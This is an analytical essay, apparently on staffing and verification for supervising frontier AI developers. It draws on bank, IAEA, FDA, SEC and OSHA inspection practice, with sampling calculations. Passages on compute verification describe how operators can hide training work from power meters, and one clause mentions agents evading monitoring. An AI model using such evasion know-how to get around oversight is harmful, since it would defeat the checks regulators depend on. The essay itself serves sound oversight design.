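Regulators send more people to banks that worry them, so in a simple comparison, the most closely supervised banks would be in the most trouble and supervision would look harmful.

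In *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020) used the Federal Reserve's geography to estimate the effect of closer supervision. Supervisors in each of the Fed's 12 districts give special attention to that district's largest banks. A medium-sized bank may rank among the top five in a district with few large banks, while a very similar one in New York ranks far down the list. Records of supervisors' working time confirmed that the top-ranked banks received more attention than their size, complexity and risk would explain. The economists matched these banks with similar ones that ranked lower in other districts. The banks with more supervision had less risky loans and steadier results, and suffered less when the industry did badly. They did not grow more slowly or earn less.

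That result is encouraging for anyone who fears that close supervision of AI developers would slow progress, but a bank's growth is only loosely comparable to a developer's research. It also concerns extra attention to banks that already had supervisors, so it does not show how much the first few supervisors achieve.

In 1983, the Federal Home Loan Bank that supervised savings and loan associations, or thrifts, in Texas and four neighbouring states moved from Little Rock to Dallas, and only 11 of its 48 supervisory staff moved with it. *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021) compares thrifts in that district with thrifts elsewhere, before and after the move. The district's examiners made fewer visits, and its thrifts took more risks, expanding quickly into speculative property lending. More of them later failed, at greater public cost.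 The failures are harder to attribute to the loss of staff than the earlier change in lending is, because oil prices collapsed in 1986 and hurt the same region.

The loss of experienced supervisors, who had stayed in Arkansas, was enough to affect these thrifts even though the rules had not changed. The NRC's recent departures are therefore more worrying than the percentage suggests, since Commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators that they included "many senior executives and subject matter experts" (Bloomberg Law, *US Nuclear Regulators Show Concern Over Staffing Impacts on Work*, 2026).

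*Resource Allocation in Bank Supervision* (Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend, 2022) uses the working hours of Federal Reserve supervisors to estimate the effects of supervision and the supervisors' aims. Larger banks took more hours, but a bank twice as large took fewer than twice as many. This suggests that an AI developer's revenue is a poor guide to how many supervisors it needs.

After the 2008 crisis, the Federal Reserve shifted supervision hours towards the largest banks. By the model's estimate, this raised the average risk across all banks, because smaller ones received less attention. The shift may still have been sensible, since the failure of a very large bank does far more damage. An AI agency that builds permanent teams for six developers would face the same tradeoff, because it would have less time for everyone else it oversees.

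### Thirty-one open findings at Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023, a day after customers withdrew more than $40 billion. Its supervisors at the Federal Reserve had seen many of its weaknesses. *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), published by Michael Barr, then the vice chair for supervision, reports that the bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as its peers.

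Supervisors issued six findings on the bank's management of cash and funding in November 2021. They had noted weaknesses in how it handled interest-rate risk in three successive annual examinations, without making a formal finding. In August 2022 they downgraded their rating of the bank's governance and began to prepare an agreement requiring it to improve. Seven months later they had still not finished the agreement.

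Barr attributed this only partly to staffing levels, although the Federal Reserve's supervisory staff fell by 3 percent between 2016 and 2022 while the banking sector's assets grew by 37 percent. The bank had tripled in size in two years, and its supervisors were slow to see how much more dangerous its weaknesses had become. Staff also described pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before reaching a conclusion. In the terms of Becker's model, a high chance of detection did not bring a high chance of a timely consequence.

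A larger team might have made this worse by adding to the list of findings that nobody was enforcing. An AI agency could set a deadline for each serious finding and decide in advance what will happen if the developer misses it. This would require few extra staff, though it would give supervisors less discretion.

### The case for supervising AI developers

Wills argues in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* that governments should supervise these companies much as they supervise banks. A law would forbid certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer accepted supervision. Officials would start by receiving regular reports on the developer's work, safety measures and test results. They could then request more information, observe internal meetings and interview employees at any level. If they found a serious risk,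 they could delay a release, require changes or, in an extreme case, revoke a licence.

Wills's main reason is that nobody yet knows enough to write good detailed rules, and they would soon be out of date. Supervisors can learn first and tighten their demands if the danger grows. They can also learn about new capabilities before a company announces them and find out how it uses its models internally.

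The same freedom of judgement creates most of the drawbacks. Officials may treat companies inconsistently, and a company may not know what it has to do to comply. Supervisors may become too deferential to an industry that pays far more than their agency does, or so strict that they block useful work. Their files would also attract spies and hackers. A separate team for each developer would reduce this last risk a little, because a leak from one team need not expose the secrets of all six.

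In the full article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills argues that governments should use supervision only if no other approach can do the job, if the goal matters more than the risks of giving officials so much discretion, and if supervision could actually achieve it. The first condition is hard to establish yet, because California's law and the EU's enforcement powers have both been in force for less than a year. The bank studies support the claim that supervision can work, at least where supervisors know how to recognize a dangerous loan.

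Wills gives computing power as an example of what could bring a company under supervision. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue against relying on this measure. They point to o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 that beat many larger models at mathematics and coding but almost certainly fell below the usual threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> training operations. The operations are also difficult to count, because a regulator would have to decide, for example, whether to include failed training runs or the computing power used to produce artificial training data.

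Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the firm instead, perhaps once its annual spending on AI research passes a set amount. Regulating the firm would cover risks that aren't tied to any one model, such as an employee sabotaging safety systems or the theft of a valuable training method. A spending threshold could miss a small company that reaches the frontier cheaply. Ball and Ramakrishnan also leave open how strict the duties should be, so their argument does not by itself support bank-style supervision.

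Supervising firms rather than individual models makes close supervision easier to staff. By one estimate, only five to ten American firms work at the frontier, and that number does not rise each time one of them releases a model. A team that stays with one firm can apply what it learns from one model to the next. The team would not necessarily need to work on site, since most of the evidence is digital, and British bank supervisors generally work from their own offices. Visits would still make sense for material too sensitive to leave the building, especially model weights.

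### Six developers, 90 to 120 people

If each developer needed 15 to 20 supervisors, six developers would need 90 to 120 and ten would need 150 to 200. If each supervisor cost $250,000 a year including overheads, supervising six developers would cost $22.5 million to $30 million a year, two to three times the budget of CAISSI (formerly CAISI), the American testing centre. Nuclear and bank regulators recover much of this kind of cost by charging fees to the firms they supervise.

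At the NRC's level of about 3.4 people per site, supervising six developers would take only about 20 people. That is probably too few, because the NRC supervises reactors, whose designs change slowly, and has spent decades working out what its inspectors should check.

Existing teams fall between these figures:

| Team | People | Per developer, if there are six |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office, people working on enforcement | About 35 | 6 |
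| EU AI Office, compliance and safety units | 72 | 12 |
| The same units with all 38 planned posts | 110 | 18 |
| UK AI Security Institute, technical staff | Over 100 | 17 |
| DIGIT, New York | One full-time hire by September 2026 | Less than 1 |

The planned posts would bring EU staffing up to the level of the bank teams, but the two units also write guidance and deal with smaller providers, so many of their 110 people would not be free to follow one company. The British institute has enough technical staff, but they spend much of their time on research and cannot require a company to show them anything.

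The bank figure is an uncertain target. A frontier developer has fewer lines of business than JPMorgan, so it may need a smaller supervisory team. But other differences could call for a larger one. AI supervisors would have to develop many of their measures as they went along, whereas bank supervisors already have agreed measures of capital and liquidity. The product under supervision can also change substantially within months.

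With 35 people, the AI Office could give each of six developers a permanent team of four and keep 11 specialists to move between them. Four people could read a developer's internal safety reports, follow up incidents and meet its staff every week. They would have to borrow specialists to rerun an important test or examine security in depth, and problems at two developers at once could occupy all 11. Each resignation from a team would remove a quarter of the staff who knew that developer.

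## What can a small inspectorate verify by sampling?

A team of four can rerun a random sample of the tests a developer reports and read a random sample of its logs, even though it cannot check them all. It can calculate how likely those samples are to expose a false claim. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has used this approach for decades in its safeguards, the checks it makes that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

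The IAEA is large compared with AI oversight bodies, but its task is large too. Its safeguards department has around 870 staff, according to *Safeguards*, an issue of the IAEA's bulletin that is now some years old. That is six times as many as the EU AI Office has. About 275 of them are inspectors who regularly go into the field, though the title of heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! 350 inspectors for global nuclear safety* gives a higher count. The IAEA reports that its inspectors covered more than 1,300 facilities and other locations in 190 states in 2024. The agency carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications across 191 states in 2025, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

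IAEA inspectors spent just over 14,000 days in the field in 2023, according to the agency's count in Nuclear Engineering International. That is about 11 days per location, whereas the American nuclear regulator devotes the equivalent of three full-time people to each plant. The IAEA can manage with far less because its job is narrower. It checks whether nuclear material is still where the state says it is, and leaves plant safety to others.

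Money is still tight. The IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) gives nuclear verification €171.4 million for 2026, or 39 percent of the operational budget. That is the same as in 2025, with no increase for inflation, although the agency expects more facilities and more complex ones. Some members also pay late. In May 2026, €124.2 million of the previous year's contributions, nearly a third of the total, was still outstanding, according to the *EU Statement on Agenda item 2* from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS).

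### From the account books to the storeroom

The usual procedure for a state with a full safeguards agreement has four steps:

1. The state declares what it has. A national authority keeps accounts for each part of each facility and sends the IAEA an opening inventory, followed by reports of every receipt, shipment and loss. It also describes the design of the plant, so that inspectors know where material could go.
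2. Inspectors compare the books. They check the operator's records against the state's reports, and the shipments that one facility reports against the receipts at another. Anyone who falsifies one entry may therefore have to falsify several.
3. Inspectors check the stock. About once a year the operator counts everything and gives them a list. They count the items too, pick some at random, weigh them and measure their radiation. For the most precise results they send small samples to a laboratory.
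4. Inspectors compare the stock with the books. Suppose a plant began the year with 100 kg of plutonium, received 40 kg and shipped 38 kg. It should have 102 kg. If the measurements add up to 101.6 kg, ordinary measurement error may explain the difference, but a gap of several kilograms would need an investigation.

Seals and cameras help inspectors detect what happened between visits. A seal shows the next inspector whether someone has opened a container, though it does not prevent them from doing so. If the seal is intact, the inspector can usually rely on the earlier measurement, which saves a great deal of work. Cameras record whether anything large has moved through a storage hall or a reactor pond. In 2025 the agency maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua. That is more than 80 seals for each of the 275 inspectors.

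### How many items to check

Suppose a list has *N* items, of which *d* are false, and inspectors check *n* of them at random. Any one false item escapes with probability 1 − *n*/*N*, so all of them escape with a probability of about (1 − *n*/*N*)<sup>*d*</sup>. If the agency accepts a chance *β* of missing every false item, it needs

*n* ≈ *N*(1 − *β*<sup>1/*d*</sup>).

With 100 items, 5 of them false, and a *β* of 0.1, the formula gives 100 × (1 − 0.1<sup>1/5</sup>), or about 37 checks. If only one item is false, the number rises to 90.

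| Items on the list | False items | Checks for a 90% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 37 |
| 100 | 1 | 90 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 45 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 900 |
| 10,000 | 500 | 46 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 9,000 |

If 5 percent of the entries are false, the sample size needed to find a false one hardly depends on the length of the list. A small agency can therefore check very long lists for widespread falsification, but sampling is close to useless for finding a single false entry.

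Inspectors don't know *d*, so the IAEA derives it from the harm it wants to prevent. It treats 8 kg of plutonium as a "significant quantity", roughly the amount a first bomb might need. If each container holds 1.6 kg, a state would have to empty five of them to get that much, as in the first row of the table. The state could instead take a little from every container. Almost any sample would then include an affected one, but inspectors would need a precise instrument to detect the loss.

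The agency needs fewer checks if its aim is to deter breaches. With the €1.5 billion fine in the earlier example, it has to detect about half of them, allowing for cases it cannot prove or loses on appeal. If 5 items in 100 are false, 13 checks give it about a one-in-two chance of finding at least one.

These figures all assume that the state hands over its list before it learns which items inspectors will pick, and that a check always detects a false item. If each check has only a 50 percent chance of detecting a false item, inspectors need 74 checks instead of 37. If only one of the 100 items is false, even checking all of them would then find it only half the time.

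### What Iraq left off the list

Before 1991, inspectors regularly visited the nuclear facilities Iraq had declared and found nothing to object to. Iraq was meanwhile secretly working to enrich uranium for weapons, partly at a research centre the inspectors visited. After the Gulf War, heise online recounts, traces of uranium turned up on the clothing of people Iraq had held hostage at nuclear facilities, and the IAEA hurriedly sent 35 inspectors.

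No sample size would have exposed the programme, because inspectors sample only from the *N* items that the state declares. The agency had been testing whether Iraq's declaration was correct, but had few ways to test whether it was complete.

The IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol, a model agreement, in 1997. A state that accepts it must declare uranium mines, fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material, the manufacture of equipment such as centrifuges, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit these places with notice of usually 24 hours and sometimes two hours. They can wipe surfaces to collect particles that reveal past work with uranium or plutonium. The agency compares the declarations and the inspectors' findings with satellite images, trade data and information from governments to help it decide where to look.

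States can refuse the protocol. According to an older IAEA brochure, 136 states had it in force, more than two thirds of those with safeguards agreements. In a 2026 EEAS statement, the EU called the protocols "indispensable" for assurance about undeclared material. States that declare little or no nuclear material can also be exempt from most reporting and inspection. The IAEA's board tightened this exemption in 2005, but some states still use the original text, and the IAEA no longer draws any conclusion about them. AI laws with size thresholds have a similar weakness, since a developer can avoid having to report by understating its computing power.

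### Iran since June 2025

Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and the IAEA planned to inspect it the next day. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on the morning of the planned inspection, and the United States later joined in. By the end of the month the agency had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety (IAEA, 2026). In November 2026 it still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026).

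The IAEA estimates that before the war Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent, close to weapons grade. Iran has not told the agency how much survived or where it is. A US–Iranian accord in June 2026 seemed to promise inspections. IAEA head Rafael Grossi said that inspectors would first check whether their seals were intact and whether anything was missing (Kelly, 2026, *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*). By mid-November, inspectors had not returned to any of the bombed sites. Their only inspections in Iran in the latest quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*).

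The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of a bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium within one month, as it reminded Iran in a letter soon after the attacks (IAEA, 2025). It has now gone about 17 months without checking Iran's stock, though it has not concluded that Iran diverted the material. In June 2026 Australia's Permanent Mission to the United Nations in Vienna noted "with grave concern" that the agency could draw no conclusion about the declared material at key sites.

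An AI agency would lose track much faster, because a developer can train and release a new model in well under 17 months. Making refusal to cooperate an offence would partly remedy this. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that an agreement could define a lack of cooperation as a procedural violation, and that inspectors could take it as a sign of something worse. The EU AI Office can already fine a provider for refusing, but the American and British testing institutes cannot.

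### Which of a developer's claims could an agency sample?

To verify by sampling, an inspectorate needs a list of similar items, each of which an inspector can confirm or refute. Some of what AI developers report takes this form.

| Claim | Item to sample | Possible check | What the check would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results of a safety test | One attempt at a task | Regrade the record or rerun the task | A test too weak to find the danger |
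| Computing power used in training | One job, or part of one | Compare it with billing and power records, or recompute it | Jobs on undeclared machines |
| Chips in a data centre | One chip | Read its identification number | Chips held elsewhere |
| Internal use of a model | One logged session | Read the log and compare it with other records | Sessions that nobody logged |
| "Acceptable" remaining risk | None agreed | Expert judgement | Depends on the expert |

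A small inspectorate should probably start by sampling test results. Suppose a developer tests whether its model can carry out cyberattacks and records 2,000 attempts with a grade for each. If 5 percent of the grades are wrong, an agency that regrades 46 attempts has a 90 percent chance of finding at least one error. Honest graders make mistakes too, so the agency should decide in advance how many errors would justify a full check.

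Rerunning the test is harder, because a model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. If a developer reports a 30 percent success rate on 200 tasks and the agency gets 36 percent, chance could explain the difference, but it would be unlikely to explain a result of 45 percent. The agency would also need exactly the same model version, tools and time limit. Weighing plutonium is easier to repeat, although nuclear inspectors must also allow for measurement error.

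Logs of internal use are easy to sample but also easy to edit. A developer could send the agency a digital fingerprint of each day's log, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the log. The developer would keep the log itself until an inspector asked for particular entries. The fingerprint would cost almost nothing, but it would not reveal agent sessions the developer never logged, so inspectors would also need to compare the log with a separate source, such as the record of which chips were busy.

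The most important claims in a safety report often cannot be divided into units for sampling. An agency cannot draw 37 items from the statement that a model's safeguards are adequate, or that a company would notice if its agents began to evade monitoring. AI also has no equivalent of the 8 kg of plutonium that nuclear inspectors use to judge how much falsification matters. Experts disagree widely about where to set such a threshold even for computing power, which can be counted. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which cap the number of operations used to train a model. The caps range from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup>, a thousandfold difference.

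### Checking computing power

Regulators in the EU, the United States and the UK have relied on developers' own figures for computing power, and none has an independent technical way to verify them, according to Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. The simplest proposals use records that companies already keep. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), cloud providers would report each customer's total to the US export control agency or accredited auditors twice a year, and support it with billing and usage records. They would calculate it as

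operations = peak operations per second of one chip × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips.

A developer that runs 100,000 chips for 90 days, each at 40 percent of a peak rate of 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, performs about 3.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. If the developer claimed a utilisation of 12 percent, the calculated total would fall to 9.3 × 10<sup>25</sup>, just below the threshold in California's law. Bills show how many chips a customer rented and for how long, but not necessarily how much of the chips' capacity was used, so utilisation is the figure to check most carefully. A customer could also split its work among several providers, so the proposal would have the providers share information.

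China already combines declarations with sampling. Operators report their computing capacity every quarter, and officials make random visits to at least a tenth of machine rooms, according to *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026). By the sampling rule, if 5 rooms are misreported, a one-tenth sample has a 41 percent chance of including at least one of them. The chance rises to 88 percent if 20 are misreported. The visits check how much capacity exists, but officials learn little from them about what it computes.

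Inspectors can check the work itself by repeating parts of it. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a method that divides a training run into blocks so that a client can recompute a few at random. If someone has tampered with 100 blocks out of 1,000, recomputing ten gives about a 65 percent chance of finding at least one that was altered. The checker needs access to the data, the model and suitable chips, which are what a frontier developer most wants to protect.

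Other researchers want to measure machines from outside. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the electric current that one Nvidia chip drew during permitted work, then looked for departures from that pattern. The method flagged at least 99.9 percent of the intervals that contained forbidden training and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 10,000 separately monitored chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day, which would be a problem for a small agency. The method can also fail if the original recording is incomplete or the operator has corrupted it.

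Power readings are also a weak guide to how much work a machine has done, because operations vary in how much energy they use. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found that an operator could hide work equal to at least 41 percent of a machine's capacity from a power meter. When the verifier could also rerun the declared work, under the tightest restrictions they considered, the limit on hidden work fell to about 6 percent. Six percent of the 100,000-chip cluster's peak capacity over 90 days is still about 4.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, more than four times the level at which the EU AI Act presumes systemic risk.

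None of these checks would find an undeclared data centre, and undeclared sites were also the problem in Iraq. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) proposes searching a country's electricity accounts for such data centres, but it does not cover sites that generate their own power. Inspectors could also compare declarations with records of chip sales. The risk is smaller for a domestic regulator than for the IAEA, because a company would have to hide a very large building, its electricity bills and its staff from its own government.

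Much of the more ambitious equipment does not exist yet. Ansari cites an estimate that meters built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely enough. Baker and colleagues take a similar view of most technical methods and consider interviews and whistleblower programmes the most ready for use.

The November 2026 open letter to EU leaders came from The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, with support from two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. Uuk reports that it called for the capacity to verify developers' claims about computing power and evaluation results, and asked the Commission to follow up its information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. Checking the two kinds of claim would take very different amounts of work. The AI Office could start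 checking evaluation results now, at least for released models, because it can already demand the records. If regrading one attempt took half an hour, one specialist could regrade 46 in about three days.

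## How should an agency choose whom to inspect, and when?

An inspectorate that can regrade 46 test attempts in three days still has to decide whose tests to regrade and when. Regulators with thousands of sites and a few hundred inspectors make this choice all the time. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspects the factories that make medicines for the American market, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) examines the firms that manage other people's investments. Both have missed disasters, and other regulators can learn from the reasons.

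### One inspection for every four or five drug plants

In January 2024 the FDA had 4,743 drug plants to inspect, 2,763 of them abroad, according to GAO's *Drug Safety* (2024). It carried out 1,065 inspections in fiscal year 2023, 36 percent fewer than in 2019.

| Location | Plants (January 2024) | Inspections in 2019 | Inspections in 2023 | Inspections per 100 plants, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
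| India | 592 | 305 | 212 | 36 |
| China | 487 | 167 | 90 | 18 |
| All foreign countries | 2,763 | 977 | 621 | 22 |
| United States | 1,980 | 694 | 444 | 22 |

These figures leave out plants for which the FDA accepted a European regulator's inspection report instead of sending its own staff.

The main constraint is staffing. In June 2024, 51 of about 267 investigator posts were vacant, including seven of the nine in China. Over the previous 33 months, the FDA had hired 105 investigators into its main pool and lost 105. Some investigators travel up to 75 percent of the time, and a new one may need two or three years of training, as GAO notes elsewhere. An agency can therefore have nearly as many inspectors as before but inspect less, because more of them are beginners.

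In March 2025 the US health department proposed to cut about 3,500 posts from the FDA, which then had almost 20,000. By December the agency had not published how it would distribute the cuts, according to GAO's *FDA’s Oversight Responsibilities*. Ivy Sweeney, a deputy director of the FDA's drug inspectorate, told a conference in March 2026 that the inspectorate had just over 200 investigators and hoped to add about 45 (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA official*). Waldman and Roberts (2025), in *Foreign Food Safety Inspections Hit Historic Low After Trump Cuts*, found fewer FDA inspections of foreign food plants than in any year since 2011, except during the pandemic. About two dozen current and former officials blamed the staff cuts.

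### How the FDA ranks plants

Some inspections more or less choose themselves. The FDA may visit a plant before it approves a new drug, and it makes "for-cause" visits after a complaint, a report of a faulty product or an earlier violation. For routine visits it uses a ranking:

1. The FDA's drug centre compiles a catalogue of every plant that makes drugs for the American market.
2. A statistical model gives each plant a risk score.
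3. The centre uses the scores and other information to draw up a list of priorities for the year.
4. The inspectorate reports how many visits it can manage, and the centre requests that number.

The factors the FDA lists for the score include the type of plant, the time since its last routine inspection, its record and that of its country or region, trusted foreign regulators' findings, how many patients take its products, and how dangerous those products are if something goes wrong. Recalls and defect reports from the manufacturer also count.

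The time factor stops a plant with a low score from going unvisited forever, but it also uses up inspections. During the pandemic, the number of plants the FDA had never inspected, or had not inspected for five years, rose. GAO found that catching up on them left fewer visits for the plants the model rated most dangerous. In 2024 the FDA planned shorter visits to some low-risk plants to free up time. Sweeney said the focus on risk had also made it impossible to visit plants routinely every two years, so there was "less predictability about when we will come".

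For-cause inspections find serious problems more often than routine ones. In 2021, when the FDA had cut back routine inspections, 30 percent of its inspections led to its most serious rating, compared with 13 percent in 2019. The percentage rose because inspectors made a larger share of their visits to places where they already suspected a problem, while the number of serious cases did not rise.

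The ranking is only as reliable as the agency's records of the sites it ranks. In late 2007 and early 2008, American patients began to have severe allergic reactions to heparin, a blood thinner made from pig intestines. The active ingredient in the suspect batches came from a plant in Changzhou, China, that the FDA had never inspected. The agency had confused the plant with another of a similar name, so its records suggested that no visit was needed. Someone in the supply chain had added a cheap substance that passed for heparin in the standard tests. The FDA received reports of 81 deaths among patients with such reactions, though it could not establish that contaminated heparin caused each one.

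Better targeting would have sent inspectors to the right plant earlier, and they might have found poor control of raw materials. But the standard tests would not have detected the contaminant, and the FDA did not publish tests that could until March 2008.

### What companies do with twelve weeks' notice

American drug plants almost never know when an inspector is coming. Foreign plants used to get up to 12 weeks' notice, and GAO warned that this may have given manufacturers time to fix problems before an inspector saw them. Notice does some good if the fix lasts, but a company might fix the paperwork instead of the problem.

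Ranbaxy, then one of India's largest makers of generic drugs, did this on a large scale. A former employee, Dinesh Thakur, wrote to the FDA in August 2005 that the company was inventing test results. Inspectors visited one of its main plants the following February, but the FDA did not block imports from that plant and another until September 2008. The journalist Katherine Eban later reported in *Fortune* that employees had prepared for inspections by creating missing documents and backdating them. In 2013 Ranbaxy pleaded guilty to seven felonies and agreed to pay $500 million. The FDA had a good tip and inspected the right plant, but took three years to act fully on what it learned.

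That year Altaf Lal, the new head of the FDA's office in India, proposed making every inspection there a surprise or a short-notice visit. In January 2014, investigators due at a plant in northern India on a Monday suspected that the managers knew they were coming, so they arrived on Sunday instead. In the quality control laboratory, which they expected to be quiet, they found dozens of workers backdating records. This account comes from a book extract by Eban, partly reproduced on the blog Chemjobber (2019). According to Eban, the share of inspections that led to the most serious rating rose by almost 60 percent under the new rules. The FDA nevertheless ended the experiment in 2015.

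The FDA began a more careful experiment in March 2022, comparing surprise visits (no more than 72 hours' notice) with visits announced at least eight weeks ahead. The agency plans about 250 of each in India and China. The experiment was about 62 percent complete in March 2026, so the best evidence on surprise visits is not yet available. The early visits showed some of the practical problems. One plant had gone out of business, another was not ready for inspection, and twice a foreign regulator was already on site. For safety, the FDA also sends two investigators on each surprise visit, whereas most inspectors used to travel alone.

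In May 2025 the FDA announced that it would make more surprise visits abroad without waiting for the results. Its India office made 47 percent of its inspections unannounced in the 2025 fiscal year and 87 percent in the first part of 2026, according to the FDA (2026). In China the share rose from 19 to 61 percent. The change in India looks smaller in absolute numbers. The office made about 66 surprise visits out of 76 inspections in the first part of 2026, compared with about 65 out of 139 in all of fiscal 2025, so it had made far fewer announced visits.

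Surprise inspections also work only if inspectors can get in. FDA staff have no legal authority to demand entry to a foreign plant, as FDA Law Blog's *Commissioner Makary Renews Tough Talk About Instituting Unannounced Foreign Inspections* points out. They can, however, threaten to stop the plant's products at the border.

### How the SEC examined Madoff and missed the fraud

The SEC examined 2,362 registered investment advisers in the 2023 fiscal year, about 15 percent of the total, and forecast 14 percent for each of the next two years (Private Funds CFO's *SEC*). At 15 percent, an adviser would wait nearly seven years between examinations if the SEC took them in turn. It prioritizes advisers it has never examined, especially newly registered ones, according to Mondaq's *SEC's 2026 Examination Priorities for Investment Advisers*.

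The SEC will probably examine a smaller share of firms. Its 2026 budget request sought significantly fewer staff and predicted a significant decline in that share, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2025). The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, said in November 2025 that examinations "should not be a 'gotcha' exercise" and that publishing the year's priorities should help firms prepare (WilmerHale's *SEC Division of Examinations’ Fiscal Year 2026 Priorities* (2025)). Announcing a subject is less risky than announcing a date, because firms can prepare for a subject by making real improvements, such as tightening their cybersecurity. But firms also learn which subjects examiners are likely to skip.

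Bernard Madoff's fraud shows that an agency may gain little from choosing the right firm to inspect. Madoff claimed to be trading shares and options for clients but was paying earlier investors with money from later ones. When the scheme collapsed in December 2008, clients' statements showed about $65 billion, most of which did not exist. The SEC's inspector general found in 2009 that the agency had received six substantial complaints since 1992 and had conducted three examinations and two investigations. One complaint, a 2005 memo by the financial analyst Harry Markopolos, listed about 30 warning signs and argued that Madoff was probably running a Ponzi scheme.

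The examiners of 2004 and 2005 knew a lot about trading, so they mostly checked instead whether Madoff was trading ahead of customers' orders. Two offices examined him at the same time and didn't realise it until he told them. One team drafted a letter asking an outside body for records of his trades but never sent it, because the answer would have taken too long to analyse. In 2006 Madoff gave investigators the number of his account at the central depository that holds American shares. He later said he had expected to be caught the following Monday, but nobody made the check that would have exposed him.

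Examiners questioned Madoff for years without uncovering his fraud, which they would have found in a day or so by checking an outside record. More examiners might not have helped, because those already on the case accepted his documents and tested the wrong claim.

### What the controlled studies found

Inspections of drug plants and investment advisers, like those of banks, are poor evidence of what inspections achieve, because regulators choose the firms that worry them. Workplace safety offers better evidence because some agencies have chosen workplaces by lottery. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces in California with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Levine (2012) told Congress that the inspected workplaces had 9 percent fewer injuries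 and 26 percent lower compensation costs. The paper found no effect on jobs, wages or sales.

In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) studied a programme in which OSHA, the federal safety agency, had assigned some inspections at random. Each inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a reduction of about 9 percent. They used machine learning to predict where inspections would prevent the most injuries, and estimated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many by inspecting those places. Inspecting the places where it expected the most injuries would have worked nearly as well. This helps a small agency, which can estimate how dangerous a place is far more easily than how much an inspection would reduce the danger.

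*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) tested what happens when an agency adds inspections without targeting them. The sample had 960 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, according to J-PAL, a research network. The pollution regulator doubled the inspection rate for plants in the treatment group and assigned the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly, and the random visits found fewer extreme polluters than the visits the regulator chose itself.

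The regulator had already been targeting its inspections heavily. Half of the plants got less than one visit a year, while those it expected to pollute most might get ten. Duflo and colleagues estimated that a visit the regulator chose cut pollution three times as much as a random one. This ratio comes from simulations with a model fitted to the experiment, so it is less certain than the finding that the extra visits had a weak effect. The regulator chose its visits with poor information about what each plant emitted, and better monitoring would have cut emissions further.

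The results from California and Gujarat seem to conflict, since random visits worked well in California and barely at all in Gujarat. Part of the explanation may be that California selected inspection sites at random only within industries it already considered hazardous.

The timing of an inspection matters as much as the choice of target. Under the US Clean Air Act, many monitors recorded particle pollution only once every six days, on dates that anyone could look up. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou 2021) used satellite data to compare monitored and unmonitored days, and found that the air was about 1.6 percent worse on average on unmonitored days, a statistically significant difference. The average effect is small, but pollution dropped briefly on monitored days mostly when a city was at risk of breaking the limit, which is when representative readings matter most. Cities also issued more air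 quality warnings on monitored days, so local governments may have helped to coordinate the drop.

These results favour targeting most inspections by risk, choosing some at random and keeping the dates unpredictable. An agency needs the random inspections, even though they achieved so little in Gujarat, because without them a firm with a low risk score could break the rules without fear of being inspected. They are also the agency's best way of finding out whether the scores are any good. Johnson and colleagues could work out where OSHA should have gone only because OSHA had used a lottery to choose some of the workplaces it inspected.

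### With six developers, choose the claim

An agency that oversees six AI developers can examine all of them every year, so it does not need to rank them. It is more useful to rank the developers' claims, such as that a model cannot help an amateur make a biological weapon, or that staff review the logs of every long-running agent. The SEC's examiners were in a similar position once they had reached Madoff's office and had to decide which of his claims to check.

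Most of the FDA's factors have a rough equivalent.

| FDA's factor for a plant | Possible equivalent for a developer's claim |
|---|---|
| Danger of the product | Harm that could follow if the claim is false |
| Number of patients exposed | Number of users, or how widely the company uses the model internally |
| Time since the last inspection | Time since anyone outside the company checked the claim |
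| The plant's record | Earlier claims that the developer had to correct |
| Findings of foreign regulators | Results from the British or American testing institute |
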